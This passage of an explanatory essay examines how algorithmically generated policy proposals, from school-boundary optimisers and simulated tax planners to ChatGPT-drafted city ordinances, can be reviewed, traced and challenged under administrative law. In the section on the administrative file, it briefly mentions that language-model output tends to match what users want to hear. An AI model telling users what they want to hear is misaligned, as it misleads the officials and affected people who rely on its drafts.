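# Making algorithmically generated policy proposals checkable and open to challenge

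## What an algorithmic policy proposal is and what it means to check one

An algorithmic policy proposal is a rule or plan for many people that a computer system has wholly or largely produced, and that humans may then adopt, change or reject. An optimisation program may draw a map of school catchment areas, a learning system may work out tax rates in a simulated economy, and a language model may draft a transport regulation. Governments have used software for supporting tasks in rulemaking for much longer. According to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese told a panel that US agencies use AI to analyse the thousands of public comments that some proposed rules attract. This use alone does not make the resulting rule algorithmic, because the term applies only where the system determined much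 of the content, such as who goes to which school or what a regulated company must do.

A reviewer has to judge such a proposal before it takes effect. The reviewer may be an official, a legislator, a judge or a member of a citizens' panel. The affected people, meaning those whose money, time, rights or duties the proposal would change, have their own reasons to check it.

### Rules and single decisions

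A plan that assigns every address in a district to a school is a rule, whereas an official's finding that one applicant's medical condition meets the legal definition of disability is a single decision made under a rule. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, the law professor Katherine Strandburg (2019) describes large decision systems as a division of labour in which agenda setters choose the goals, rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to cases. Strandburg argues that debate about explaining automated decisions has focused on what adjudicators owe the people whose cases they decide, but that rulemakers also owe explanations to the public and to the bodies that oversee them.

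The difference affects what a challenger needs to know. A person refused a benefit can often object using what they know about their own case, for instance that the file records the wrong diagnosis. A parent who objects to a boundary plan has to know how it treats other families, what goal it serves and what other maps were possible. An error in the plan also affects everyone it covers, so it is best to find it before the plan is adopted.

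### Three ways to generate a proposal

The oldest of the methods is a search for the best plan under constraints. People first list the available choices, such as which school each address feeds, and the limits that no plan may break, such as the number of places in a building. They then define an objective, which is a quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and the program searches the permitted plans for the one that scores best. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan and Mangat, 2025) applies this type of approach to a rezoning that affects more than 50,000 US students. The goals include better access for disadvantaged groups, short drives and keeping existing ties between families. Community members and policymakers help choose the goals, and survey answers determine how much weight each one gets. Changing these weights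 can change which map scores best, even if nothing about the district has changed. Similar programs have drawn up school timetables, for example in Boston.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and reward: a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that score well. To produce a policy this way, researchers need simulated people for the policy to act on. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a small artificial economy in which programs standing in for workers gather materials, trade them and build houses. Each worker learns to maximise a utility,

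u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is the money it holds, L is the labour it has done, and η is a positive number that controls how quickly extra money loses its value. Another program, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every simulated year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner learns to maximise social welfare. In one version the researchers defined this as productivity multiplied by equality.

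Training is unstable because the workers and the planner learn together, and each change in taxes alters which work is worth doing. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in a penalty for labour and then taxes, and exposed the workers to highly random tax rates before the planner began optimising fully. In a simple economy with one round of choices, the planner set nearly the same rates as the economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula. In one layout of the larger economy, with four workers and ten tax years, it improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 12% over that formula. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the paper's conclusions to any real economy, because the simulation omits much of what real people can do and the burdens those actions place on them.

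Modelling workers as only maximising utility is a strong simplification. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes an alternative. Researchers recorded volunteers playing a game about a common fund, trained networks to imitate how they played and voted, and then trained a planner to win the imitators' votes. New groups of volunteers gave the planner's rule for sharing the fund more votes than rules the researchers had devised. However, the review places most of this work at the proof-of-concept stage.

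Drafting by a language model takes the fewest steps. An official enters a topic or instructions, the model generates text patterned on documents in its training data, and staff correct the result. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations this way, using a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter typed in topic keywords, and the model produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a rule it wants to make. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule. The presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work, and a staff member understood his vision to be that employees would "proofread this machine product".

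For a reviewer, the important difference between these methods is whether they require a written objective. A search program and a planner trained by reinforcement learning both do, and a critic can dispute that objective line by line. A prompt of a few keywords contains no objective, so the reviewer has to work out from the draft how it balances, say, safety and cost, or ask the officials who accepted it.

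### Scrutability, transparency, explainability and contestability

Reviewers need what *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls scrutability, defined as "the cognitive tractability of administrative action" for those who must oversee it, contest it or take part in it. Its two parts are decisional scrutability, which is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision, and responsibility scrutability, which is whether they can identify the official or institution responsible. Caputo calls scrutability a precondition of accountability, since nobody can usefully review or punish an action they cannot understand or attribute. He writes about US federal agencies and proposes legal duties for those that use AI, but both parts of the definition fit a school district's boundary plan just as well.

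Checkability is different from transparency, explainability and contestability. Transparency means publishing the data, code and documents. Explainability means that someone can explain how the policy reaches its results in terms its audience can use. Contestability means that affected people can challenge the policy, get a reasoned reply and have the policy changed if they are right.

Publishing a great deal can even reduce scrutability. Caputo gives an example that doesn't involve AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air, had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. All of this is public, but few members of the public could follow it.

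The simulated tax schedule shows that a proposal can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose that a finance ministry ignored the warning in the paper and circulated the schedule as a draft. The draft would do well on transparency because, as Tacchetti and colleagues note, the researchers released their data and code. It would be only partly explainable. The researchers can describe the objective and the training, but the planner is a neural network, and according to the review, the outputs of such networks are often hard to interpret. The draft would not be contestable, because nobody would be obliged to answer a taxpayer who downloaded the files and objected. Responsibility would also be unclear, since the ministry could blame the model and the modellers could cite their disclaimer.

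A proposal can also be open to challenge without being checkable. An agency may run a full comment period on a draft whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, which leaves people with a right to object but little basis for a specific objection.

An explanation that satisfies one audience may be useless to another. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), contrast the builder of a system, who asks whether it works as intended, with the person subject to it, who asks whether the treatment is fair and how to get a better result next time. Lauren McFerran, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, told the panel covered by Government Executive that courts look for a rational connection between an agency's evidence, its reasoning and its decision. If nobody knows what steps the software took, the agency may be unable to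 show that connection.

Some of what a reviewer must judge is not technical. Caputo distinguishes the routine application of settled criteria to single cases from technical rulemaking, such as setting air quality standards, and from choices between values, such as drug safety against patients' access to new drugs. He warns of "values laundering", in which a system appears to settle a choice of values and so hides it behind apparent neutrality. The planner's objective contains a choice of values that looks like plain arithmetic. Because it multiplies productivity by equality, a 10% fall in equality is acceptable whenever productivity rises by a little over 11%. A legislator can reject that trade-off without knowing anything about neural networks, provided that somebody has pointed it out.

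### Rules too complex to follow and rules that make no intuitive sense

An algorithm can be hard to understand for different reasons. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, begin by setting aside two of them: the rule may be secret, or reading it may take training that the reader lacks. Both are real obstacles, but neither is specific to machine learning. Selbst and Barocas argue that machine learning is distinctive because its rules can be inscrutable and nonintuitive.

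An inscrutable rule is one with so many interdependent parts that it defies inspection, even by an expert with full access. The working test is whether a person can run the rule in their head, turning a set of facts into the right result. Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that bear on this:

- linearity: equal changes in the input bring equal changes in the output
- monotonicity: the output always moves in the same direction as the input rises
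- continuity: a small change in the input never causes a sudden jump
- dimensionality: the number of variables that the rule takes into account

An ordinary income tax with brackets does well on all of them. It depends on one variable, income. The tax rises with income without jumping, and it rises in a straight line within each bracket, so anyone can work out what they owe by hand.

A nonintuitive rule may be just as easy to run, but nobody can give a sensible explanation for its content. The simulated tax schedule is an example. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, it set marginal rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. The rates are easy to read, but it is unclear why a planner rewarded partly for equality would tax the poor hardest. The network that chose those rates, and that can choose new ones each simulated year, is inscrutable in the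 stricter sense. One proposal can therefore be nonintuitive in one part and inscrutable in another.

Designers can remedy inscrutability by providing a usable description of the rule. They can keep the policy simple from the start, or they can write a distilled rule, a short explicit rule that reproduces the behaviour of a complex learned policy. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) takes the second approach. It trains a planner to allocate resources across a network, then reduces the learned policy to rules based on the level of resources and each participant's number of connections.

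When a rule is clear but still strange, describing it better doesn't help. The reader needs to know why it was chosen. Selbst and Barocas look for the reason in records of the rule's development: the goals, the practical constraints, and the options the designers tried and dropped. For the tax schedule, such records might show whether the high rates at the bottom persist under a different objective or with a larger population, or whether they come from a quirk of a world with four workers.

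People who rely on common sense instead of the records can catch plain mistakes, but they can also reject a sound rule because it is unfamiliar or accept a bad one because it fits a familiar story. Selbst and Barocas describe a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues of a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors could see that this was wrong as medical guidance, and that the data suggested it because patients with asthma went to hospital sooner and got more intensive care. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, even an expert would not have known whether to dismiss the finding.

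Records can show that designers took care, but not that the rule is right. Selbst and Barocas say only that documented care can sometimes justify a model. Their article also concerns private firms, with credit scoring as its main example. A public rule arguably needs more than documented care, because the people subject to it cannot take their business elsewhere.

### What a reviewer must be able to answer

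In practice, checking a proposal means answering five questions. If a reviewer cannot answer one of them, either the proposal has a gap or the reviewer needs help.

1. What does the rule do? The reviewer should be able to take a described person or household and state the result without running the original system. If the draft has no operative text, as apparently happened in the Transportation Department's demonstration, there is nothing yet to review.
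2. To whom does it do it? An average can improve while one neighbourhood or income group bears the cost, so the answer has to name who gains and who loses.
3. On what evidence? Survey answers, past records and the behaviour of simulated workers support a forecast to very different degrees. Fluent text from a language model is not evidence of anything.
4. Compared with what alternatives? The 12% gain of the simulated tax schedule is a gain over one formula in one artificial world. A real proposal needs a comparison with the present rule and with the serious options that its designers turned down.
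5. Who answers for it? There should be a named person or body that chose the objective or approved the draft, can give reasons for it, and has the power to change it.

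## Establishing where the proposal came from and who answers for it

A reviewer can establish where a proposal came from and who answers for it only if the people who produced it kept a record of how they did so. Public bodies already compile an administrative record, the file of evidence, reasons and comments behind a rule. An algorithmic proposal needs more in that file, because the officials who adopt the text may not know where its content came from.

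### What the file should contain

| Item | What to keep | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Product, version, date, settings and supplier | On what evidence? |
| Instructions or objective | Every prompt in full, or the formula with its weights | To whom does the rule do it? Who answers for it? |
| Data | Records, surveys and source documents that went into the system | On what evidence? |
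| Constraints | Every limit that the system had to respect, and who set it | Compared with what alternatives? |
| Rejected alternatives | Other drafts or plans, with the reason for dropping each | Compared with what alternatives? To whom? |
| Human edits | The raw output, the adopted text and the changes between them | What does the rule do? Who answers for it? |
| Adoption statement | The reasons for the rule, over the name of the official who adopts them | Who answers for it? On what evidence? |

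Constraints are easy to overlook. If a school district sets a constraint that no school may close, its program discards every map that closes a school without scoring it. Those maps never appear among the rejected alternatives, so a parent who wants to know whether anyone considered them has to look at the constraints.

For a language model, the file needs the output as well as the prompt, because the same prompt can produce different text the next time. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, gives another reason to keep prompts. Model output tends to match what users want to hear, and a reviewer who can see the prompt can see whether the user asked for a particular conclusion.

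Much of the table follows a list of questions that Governing for Impact put to the US Office of Personnel Management about one proposed rule. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* reports that the group asked whether the agency had used AI, which product it used, how it chose the product, what prompts it entered, what output it got, what staff did with that output and how they checked it. The list does not cover constraints, rejected alternatives or the official who adopts the proposal. A reviewer needs those too, because a complete log of prompts may not show who decided that the result was right.

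### The Kingsland ordinances

The best documented case of a missing file comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for transcripts of chatbot sessions used to help write laws. Some refused and a few sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent the entire history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026.

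In December 2025 Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found draft regulations from DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and told ChatGPT to rewrite them as a Kingsland ordinance. It produced a draft in under a minute. The chatbot wrote and edited most of the document, including the standards for water and noise and the rules for testing generators. The council passed it 3–0 less than three months later. Before the vote, one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had put it together.

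Other texts took even less effort. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's investigation, some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. One prompt produced the city's policy under Title VI, the federal ban on discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The council passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written when it meets his needs. Nobody told the council about the chatbot before the vote.

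Within weeks, the city was considering suspending the data centre ordinance for 90 days, News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reported in May 2026. Staff had concluded that the ordinance needed more work, including on how it fitted the city's zoning regulations and whether the city should have taken further procedural steps before adopting it. The city manager apologised. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Spell had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires on the zoning decision.

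The missing hearing was a human mistake that could also have happened with an ordinance drafted by hand. The missing file did a different kind of damage, because council members who read the ordinance's requirements had no way to know that its standards came from DeKalb, a much more urban county, through a single prompt. Anyone who knew this could have asked whether DeKalb's noise limits suited Kingsland and what other limits Spell had considered.

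Kingsland is one city, and its case came to light because its manager was unusually open, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) describes an earlier case, in which a councillor in Porto Alegre had ChatGPT write a proposal about stolen water meters. He presented it to his colleagues unchanged, without mentioning its origin, and they passed it.

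### Notice and comment, and the duty to give reasons

US federal agencies work under stricter rules than city councils do. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets out a process called notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments and answer the significant ones. The Act also requires the agency to publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose when it adopts the final rule.

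Courts then judge the rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, trace this principle to the Supreme Court's *Overton Park* decision. They argue that later doctrines have pushed agencies to put their whole defence into the statement, which is why these preambles have grown so long.

A court must set aside an agency rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court explained that a rule is typically arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence or was too implausible to attribute to expertise. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, point out that language models are prone to these kinds of errors because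 they may invent facts or lose track of evidence in a long record.

Ascher and Lewis also draw on older cases about computer models, such as those of pollution. An agency that relies on such a model must explain its assumptions and defend its method. They argue that an agency relying on a language model must likewise explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it validated the results and why it trusts them. If courts accept this, the law already requires a good part of the file. In his piece on disclosure, Ascher adds that the duty may not reach every use of AI.

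Outsiders also have fewer chances to comment than they used to. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how the administration has restricted public participation by invoking exceptions in statutes, asking courts to intervene and working with Congress. Where an agency skips the comment stage, a challenger may have only the file to work with.

### AI drafting in US agencies in 2026

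According to Caputo, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. The inventory covers every kind of work, so the total doesn't measure how much agencies use AI in rulemaking. The clearest evidence of that use is still the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini. ProPublica obtained notes of a meeting at which the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said of their quality, "We want good enough." A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

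Other agencies use AI at other stages. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to Ascher's 2026 essay. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to classify each commenter by whether they support or oppose a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of a Bloomberg report.

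In the same report, former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI. The risk is the one McFerran raised, that nobody may be able to trace the software's steps. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports the administration's programme, also sees a legal risk. In *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, it praises AI as a way to search the federal code for duplication, but warns that a court could strike down a rule containing even a minor error. Skerry (2026) goes further in a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, arguing that the government should not use AI in rulemaking at all.

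Staff cuts add to the risk. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that the Transportation Department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, and that an Agriculture Department official has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". According to Ascher and Lewis, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that the administration set up in 2025, proposed using AI to rescind half of all federal regulations and allowed 12 minutes for a human to review each proposal.

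It is hard to find out what became of these plans. The Center for Progressive Reform describes the use of SweetREX, a deregulation tool from DOGE, at the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Public Citizen says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used the tool, and that the housing department has not commented. Both organisations follow the subject closely, yet neither can establish whether a particular tool contributed to a particular rule.

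### Challengers cannot contest AI use they cannot detect

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that this difficulty shows the limits of the APA. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) reproduces her abstract. To challenge a rule because the agency used AI improperly, a litigant has to know that the agency used AI to draft it. Agencies don't acknowledge such use in specific rulemakings, and readers can fail to recognise AI text. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials did their work properly unless there is evidence otherwise. A challenger therefore needs evidence of improper AI use before a court will open the inquiry that would produce that evidence.

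Dooling concedes that the public has never known who writes what in a regulation. Contractors and interest groups have long supplied text, and she and Rachel Potter had already warned in *Regulatory Body Shops* that relying heavily on contractors could weaken an agency's reasoning and erode its capacity to write rules. She thinks the secrecy was tolerable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing, but that AI has removed the basis for that assumption.

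The argument applies to objections about how an agency made a rule. A challenger who finds a false citation or an unanswered comment can attack the rule without knowing what caused the error. But some objections depend on where the rule came from, such as a claim that officials never deliberated.

Requesting records is the obvious way around the problem, but requests often fail. Mintz's *Democracy Forward Files Complaint for AI Transparency in Federal Government* (2025) reports that the advocacy group Democracy Forward sued four federal agencies in October 2025, alleging that they had not answered its requests for records on AI in rulemaking. A month later, the Kentucky Attorney General found in *25-ORD-365* (2025) that Louisville could withhold the ChatGPT histories of the mayor's office, which the city had classified as notes and preliminary drafts. In many places, the logs may be deleted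 before anyone can request them. Slides from the Georgia AI Advisory Council (2026) list "transitory by default" among the trends in rules for keeping such logs.

Some of the records that belong in the file may never reach the agency. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, explains that agencies tend to buy AI as an ordinary commercial product. The procurement rules for such products make it hard to compel a supplier to disclose training data or audit logs. The agency does have access to prompts, outputs and edits, because its own staff create them. The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell city employees to cite generative AI when they use it and to record each use on a form.

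Ascher suggests requesting disclosure during the comment period. If a comment gives legal and policy grounds for disclosure, the agency probably owes it a reasoned reply, even if it doesn't have to disclose anything. A refusal then goes on the record, where a judge can see it.

### Caputo's three proposals

Caputo would make much of the file a legal requirement. His proposals are meant for US agencies, and none of them is law.

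**The Model and System Dossier.** An agency that relies on a new AI system in rulemaking or in deciding cases would add a dossier on it to the administrative record. The dossier would describe:

- what the system does, and how much discretion its human reviewers have and use
- where its data came from
- how well it performs, including for different groups of people
- how it fails under deliberate attack and in unusual cases
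- how the agency will monitor it
- what explanations it can produce, and their known limits
- every change to it, and who may authorise changes
- what the supplier refuses to disclose.

The dossier's level of detail would depend on the stakes. Challengers could contest a rule by pointing to gaps in the dossier, such as a known fault that the agency had not dealt with.

The dossier mainly describes the tool, whereas Ascher's questions cover what officials did with it on one occasion. A reviewer needs both. For example, Kingsland's council could not have learned from even a perfect dossier on ChatGPT that its noise standards came from DeKalb County.

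Suppliers and agencies retrain and update AI systems all the time, and Caputo argues that some updates amount to amending the rule. He would judge whether an update is material by whether it changes the results, the factors that drive them, the groups that gain or lose, or the system's basic design. If it is, this material-model-change trigger would require the agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the likely effects. Caputo calls this lighter than full notice and comment, but he also says that the ordinary process for amending a rule should apply when an update alters the standard in operation. Agencies would need to know which process he means.

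Updating a model can change some policies after they are adopted. An update to ChatGPT cannot alter a written ordinance that a council has already adopted. But if an algorithmic tax planner sets new rates every year, retraining it could change what everyone owes without any official changing the text of the law.

**Deference to audit.** Courts have often deferred to agencies on technical questions because of the agencies' expertise. Caputo proposes that they defer to evidence of testing instead. If an agency produced the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had independent auditors confirm that the system met set standards, a court would presume that the technical parts of the agency's action were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but not merely by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. The auditors would work in agencies, in outside bodies such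 as the Government Accountability Office, and in a central office for the most important systems.

Caputo prefers this to asking agencies to explain AI outputs in the usual way, because those explanations may be rationalizations produced after the fact. The presumption could mislead if courts applied it broadly. An audit might show that a drafting model rarely invents citations, but it would not show that a particular speed limit is sensible. Caputo confines the presumption to technical matters and separately requires agencies to explain the value choices built into a system. Judges would have to enforce that boundary, and it is often unclear where a technical choice ends. Critics may also object that all this adds another layer to procedures that are already slow and costly.

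In an earlier essay, Strandburg was more hopeful about explanation. She argued that even when nobody can explain a model's inner workings, its makers can still explain the goals, data, design choices, testing and intended use. That information can serve many of the same purposes as reasons in ordinary rulemaking. Most of it would also fit in Caputo's dossier, so the two largely agree on what to write down.

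They differ on how much remains unsolved. Strandburg argues that an inscrutable model makes it harder to judge whether criteria will suit unusual cases or new situations, and harder for data scientists to work with subject experts. An audit reduces the first problem only for the cases the auditors thought to include. Both concerns are much greater when the learned model is itself the rule, as with the tax planner, than when a system has written an ordinance that anyone can read.

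### Reasons that a model writes after the choice

The last item in the file is the official's adoption of the reasons, which is hard to establish if a model wrote them. Suppose an agency's leaders decide to repeal a safety rule and then have a model draft the preamble. The preamble is published with the repeal, so it satisfies the principle that courts look at reasons given at the time of the decision. But whether those reasons are the agency's own depends on what happened before anyone prompted the model.

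In the easiest case, officials had already set out their reasons in a dated memo and the model only turned it into prose, so a reader can compare the two. Dooling would still object. She argues in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that an official with a duty to give reasons may not outsource the writing, even if the official intends to edit the result. Writing exposes problems that the writer had not seen, and an editor in a hurry tends to accept the draft's framing.

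Dooling accepts that senior officials have never written their own preambles. In her view, a rule is the work of the whole agency, so a junior lawyer may draft it, but an AI system belongs with the outside interests. Ascher's 2026 essay compares the model to a junior employee whose work needs rigorous review. Dooling and Ascher therefore disagree about whether a model counts as part of the agency. Dooling's position is stronger in one respect. A manager can ask a junior lawyer what she read and why she left something out, and can hold her responsible for the answer. A model can also generate an explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with how it produced the text.

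The problem is worse when the leaders had no reasons they could state and asked the model to supply some. Ascher and Lewis say such an agency risks a finding that it gave a "contrived" reason for a decision it had already made. A reviewer with access to the system can test the preamble by asking the system to defend the opposite decision on the same record. If this defence is just as persuasive, the preamble is poor evidence that anyone weighed the matter. The test is not conclusive, since a skilled advocate can also argue both sides.

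Sometimes the model also chose the standard. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel note that staff who ask a system to justify a standard it proposed may be unable to confirm that the justification reflects how it got there. Caputo recommends checking every citation against the record and using similar cases to test claims about what drove the result. These checks are worth doing, but the law requires the agency's reasons. If officials examine the evidence themselves and conclude that it supports the standard, their reasons are real even though they came after the model's output. Jones and Ünel think an agency is in a stronger position if its officials choose among several options, with the advantages and disadvantages of each set out by the model, than if it adopts a single proposal without further explanation.

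An agency can therefore adopt reasons written by a model as its own, but signing them is not enough. Its officials must have checked them against the evidence before the rule became final, and been willing to change the rule if the evidence did not support the reasons. That willingness is hard to prove, and the best evidence would be a draft they rejected or a provision they altered after a comment, so the file has to include rejected alternatives and human edits. Ascher and Lewis do not settle how much human involvement the law requires beyond a rubber stamp, and they expect litigation over it.

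### Whether disclosure matters if the reasons are good

Jones and Ünel predict that courts will mostly ignore how an agency used AI. If the final rule rests on evidence, answers the significant comments and explains itself coherently, a judge is unlikely to investigate how it was written without some outside reason for suspicion. A judge will strike down a rule that fails these tests regardless of who or what wrote it. On this view, disclosure adds little, because a sound rule is still sound if a model drafted it, and the law has never required agencies to name the contractors or lobbyists who supplied a paragraph.

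This is plausible as a forecast of what judges will do, but less convincing as advice for reviewers, who work before adoption and have limited time. Polished, well-organised prose is no longer evidence that somebody has thought about the subject. The praise in Kingsland's council chamber was for reasoning that the council supposed a person had done. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote a section can look for the faults that models tend to have, such as invented sources or agreement with whatever the prompt assumed.

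Jones and Ünel want agencies to disclose at which stages they used AI, what they put in and how they reviewed the output, and to invite comments on those choices. A notice that staff "used AI" would be of little use on its own, because it could mean anything from correcting a comma to drafting an entire ordinance. The reviewer should always get the whole file, and the public should get it whenever the system determined what the rule requires.

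The strongest practical objection to disclosure is that it may harm the agencies that disclose. Jones and Ünel warn that a judge who already doubts an agency's reasons may turn against the agency on learning that AI helped produce them. Under a voluntary system, only honest agencies would take that risk, so any duty to disclose would have to apply to every agency.

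## Restating the proposal as a rule people can follow

Even a complete file on where a proposal came from may not show what the proposed rule does. An ordinance from a chatbot at least has a text. A policy that a program learned by trial and reward has no text, only thousands of numbers in a neural network that nobody can apply by hand. Before people can check such a policy, somebody has to write a distilled rule for it. The work has five steps:

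1. Probe the policy by feeding it many situations and changing one input at a time.
2. Guess from its responses which few features matter.
3. Write a short rule that uses only those features, and fit any free numbers in it.
4. Measure fidelity, which is how closely the short rule matches the original.
5. Test the short rule itself on people, because good results for the original may not carry over.

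### The common-pool game

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, went through most of these steps with a game for four players. The game starts with a pool of 200 units, shown to players as flowers in a field. In each round a manager offers flowers to the players, who decide how many to return and keep the rest as earnings. The returned flowers multiply by 1.4 and go back into the pool, which holds at most 200. If the pool falls to zero, it cannot recover. Otherwise the game lasts 40 rounds, though the players don't know this in advance.

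A player who returns nothing earns the most in that round, but if everyone does this, nothing is left to share. When the manager hands out the whole pool each time, the group has to return about 71% of it to keep the pool full.

The obvious ways of sharing the pool rarely keep all four players active. Under equal shares, free riders get as much as anyone else, and only 5% of groups still had all four players active at the end. If the manager shares the pool in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, a player who returns nothing once gets nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and are out for good. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but none with all four players still active.

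Koster and colleagues then trained a planner to act as the manager. They trained networks to imitate people who had played earlier games, and rewarded the planner for the total these networks earned. When new groups of people played under the planner, they earned about 150% more than under proportional sharing, and their earnings were more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the planner and just under 0.4 under proportional sharing.

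### From the planner to a formula

The researchers plotted the planner's offers against the size of the pool and found that it shared more equally when the pool was larger. The pool tends to be full when everyone has been generous, so its size might not have been what made the offers more equal. To test this, they gave the planner false figures for the pool in games with the imitators. The supplement to the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the figure was 90% too low, the planner's offers were much like those under proportional sharing. When the figure was too high, its offers became more equal. The planner also tended to cut off free riders for one to five rounds and then bring them back with a generous offer.

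From this the researchers guessed that the size of the pool was the main feature, and wrote a rule that shifts from proportional to equal sharing as the pool fills:

share = w·R/4 + (1 − w)·R·(own contribution ÷ total contributions), with w = (R/200)^22

R is the number of flowers in the pool, the contributions are what the players returned in the previous round, and w is the weight on equal sharing. The researchers tried 101 values for the exponent and kept the one that earned the imitators the most. They did not choose it to match the planner, so the distilled rule is a new policy based on an idea from the old one.

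Suppose the pool holds 180 flowers. Then R/200 is 0.9, and 0.9 to the power of 22 is about 0.10. A player who returned nothing gets only the equal part, about 4.4 flowers. A player who returned half of the total gets another 81, or about 86 in all.

| Flowers in the pool | w | Offer to a player who returned nothing | Offer to a player who returned a quarter of the total | Offer to a player who returned half of the total |
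|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 | 47.5 | 80 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 45 | 86 |
| 160 | 0.007 | 0.3 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 |

Anyone with a calculator can use the formula to find consequences that would be very hard to see in the network. For example, the game accepts only whole numbers, so a player whose offer is below one flower cannot return anything. Under the formula, a free rider's offer reaches one flower only when the pool holds about 169, so someone who returned nothing stays out of the game until then.

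The rule can also offer heavy contributors less when the pool is larger. A player who returned half of the total is offered 86 flowers when the pool holds 180, but only 50 when it is full. This player's offer first rises and then falls as the pool grows, so the rule is not monotonic in Selbst and Barocas's terms. There may be a good reason for this, but a heavy contributor could reasonably object.

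### What happened when people played under the formula

In the second experiment, 40 groups each played under proportional sharing, the planner and the distilled rule. The planner and the distilled rule both produced higher earnings than proportional sharing, with no significant difference between them. Earnings were more equal under the distilled rule than under either of the others.

The researchers then trained new imitators and a new planner on the data from all their games. In the third experiment, with 80 groups for each policy, the new planner produced higher total earnings than the distilled rule, but earnings were again more equal under the distilled rule.

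Players clearly preferred the distilled rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. But Koster and colleagues deliberately told the two groups different things. Players under the distilled rule read that the manager would give to everyone when there were many flowers, and would favour those who had returned the most when there were few. Players under the planner read only that the manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible. The better explanation may therefore have raised the ratings as much as the better rule did. A third group, playing under the planner with a description of how it tends to behave, would have helped separate these two effects.

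The ratings also don't show that players could follow the rule. The description they read left out the formula, and the questionnaire asked whether they agreed that the policy was easy to understand but didn't ask them to work out an offer.

### Fidelity, and what an average hides

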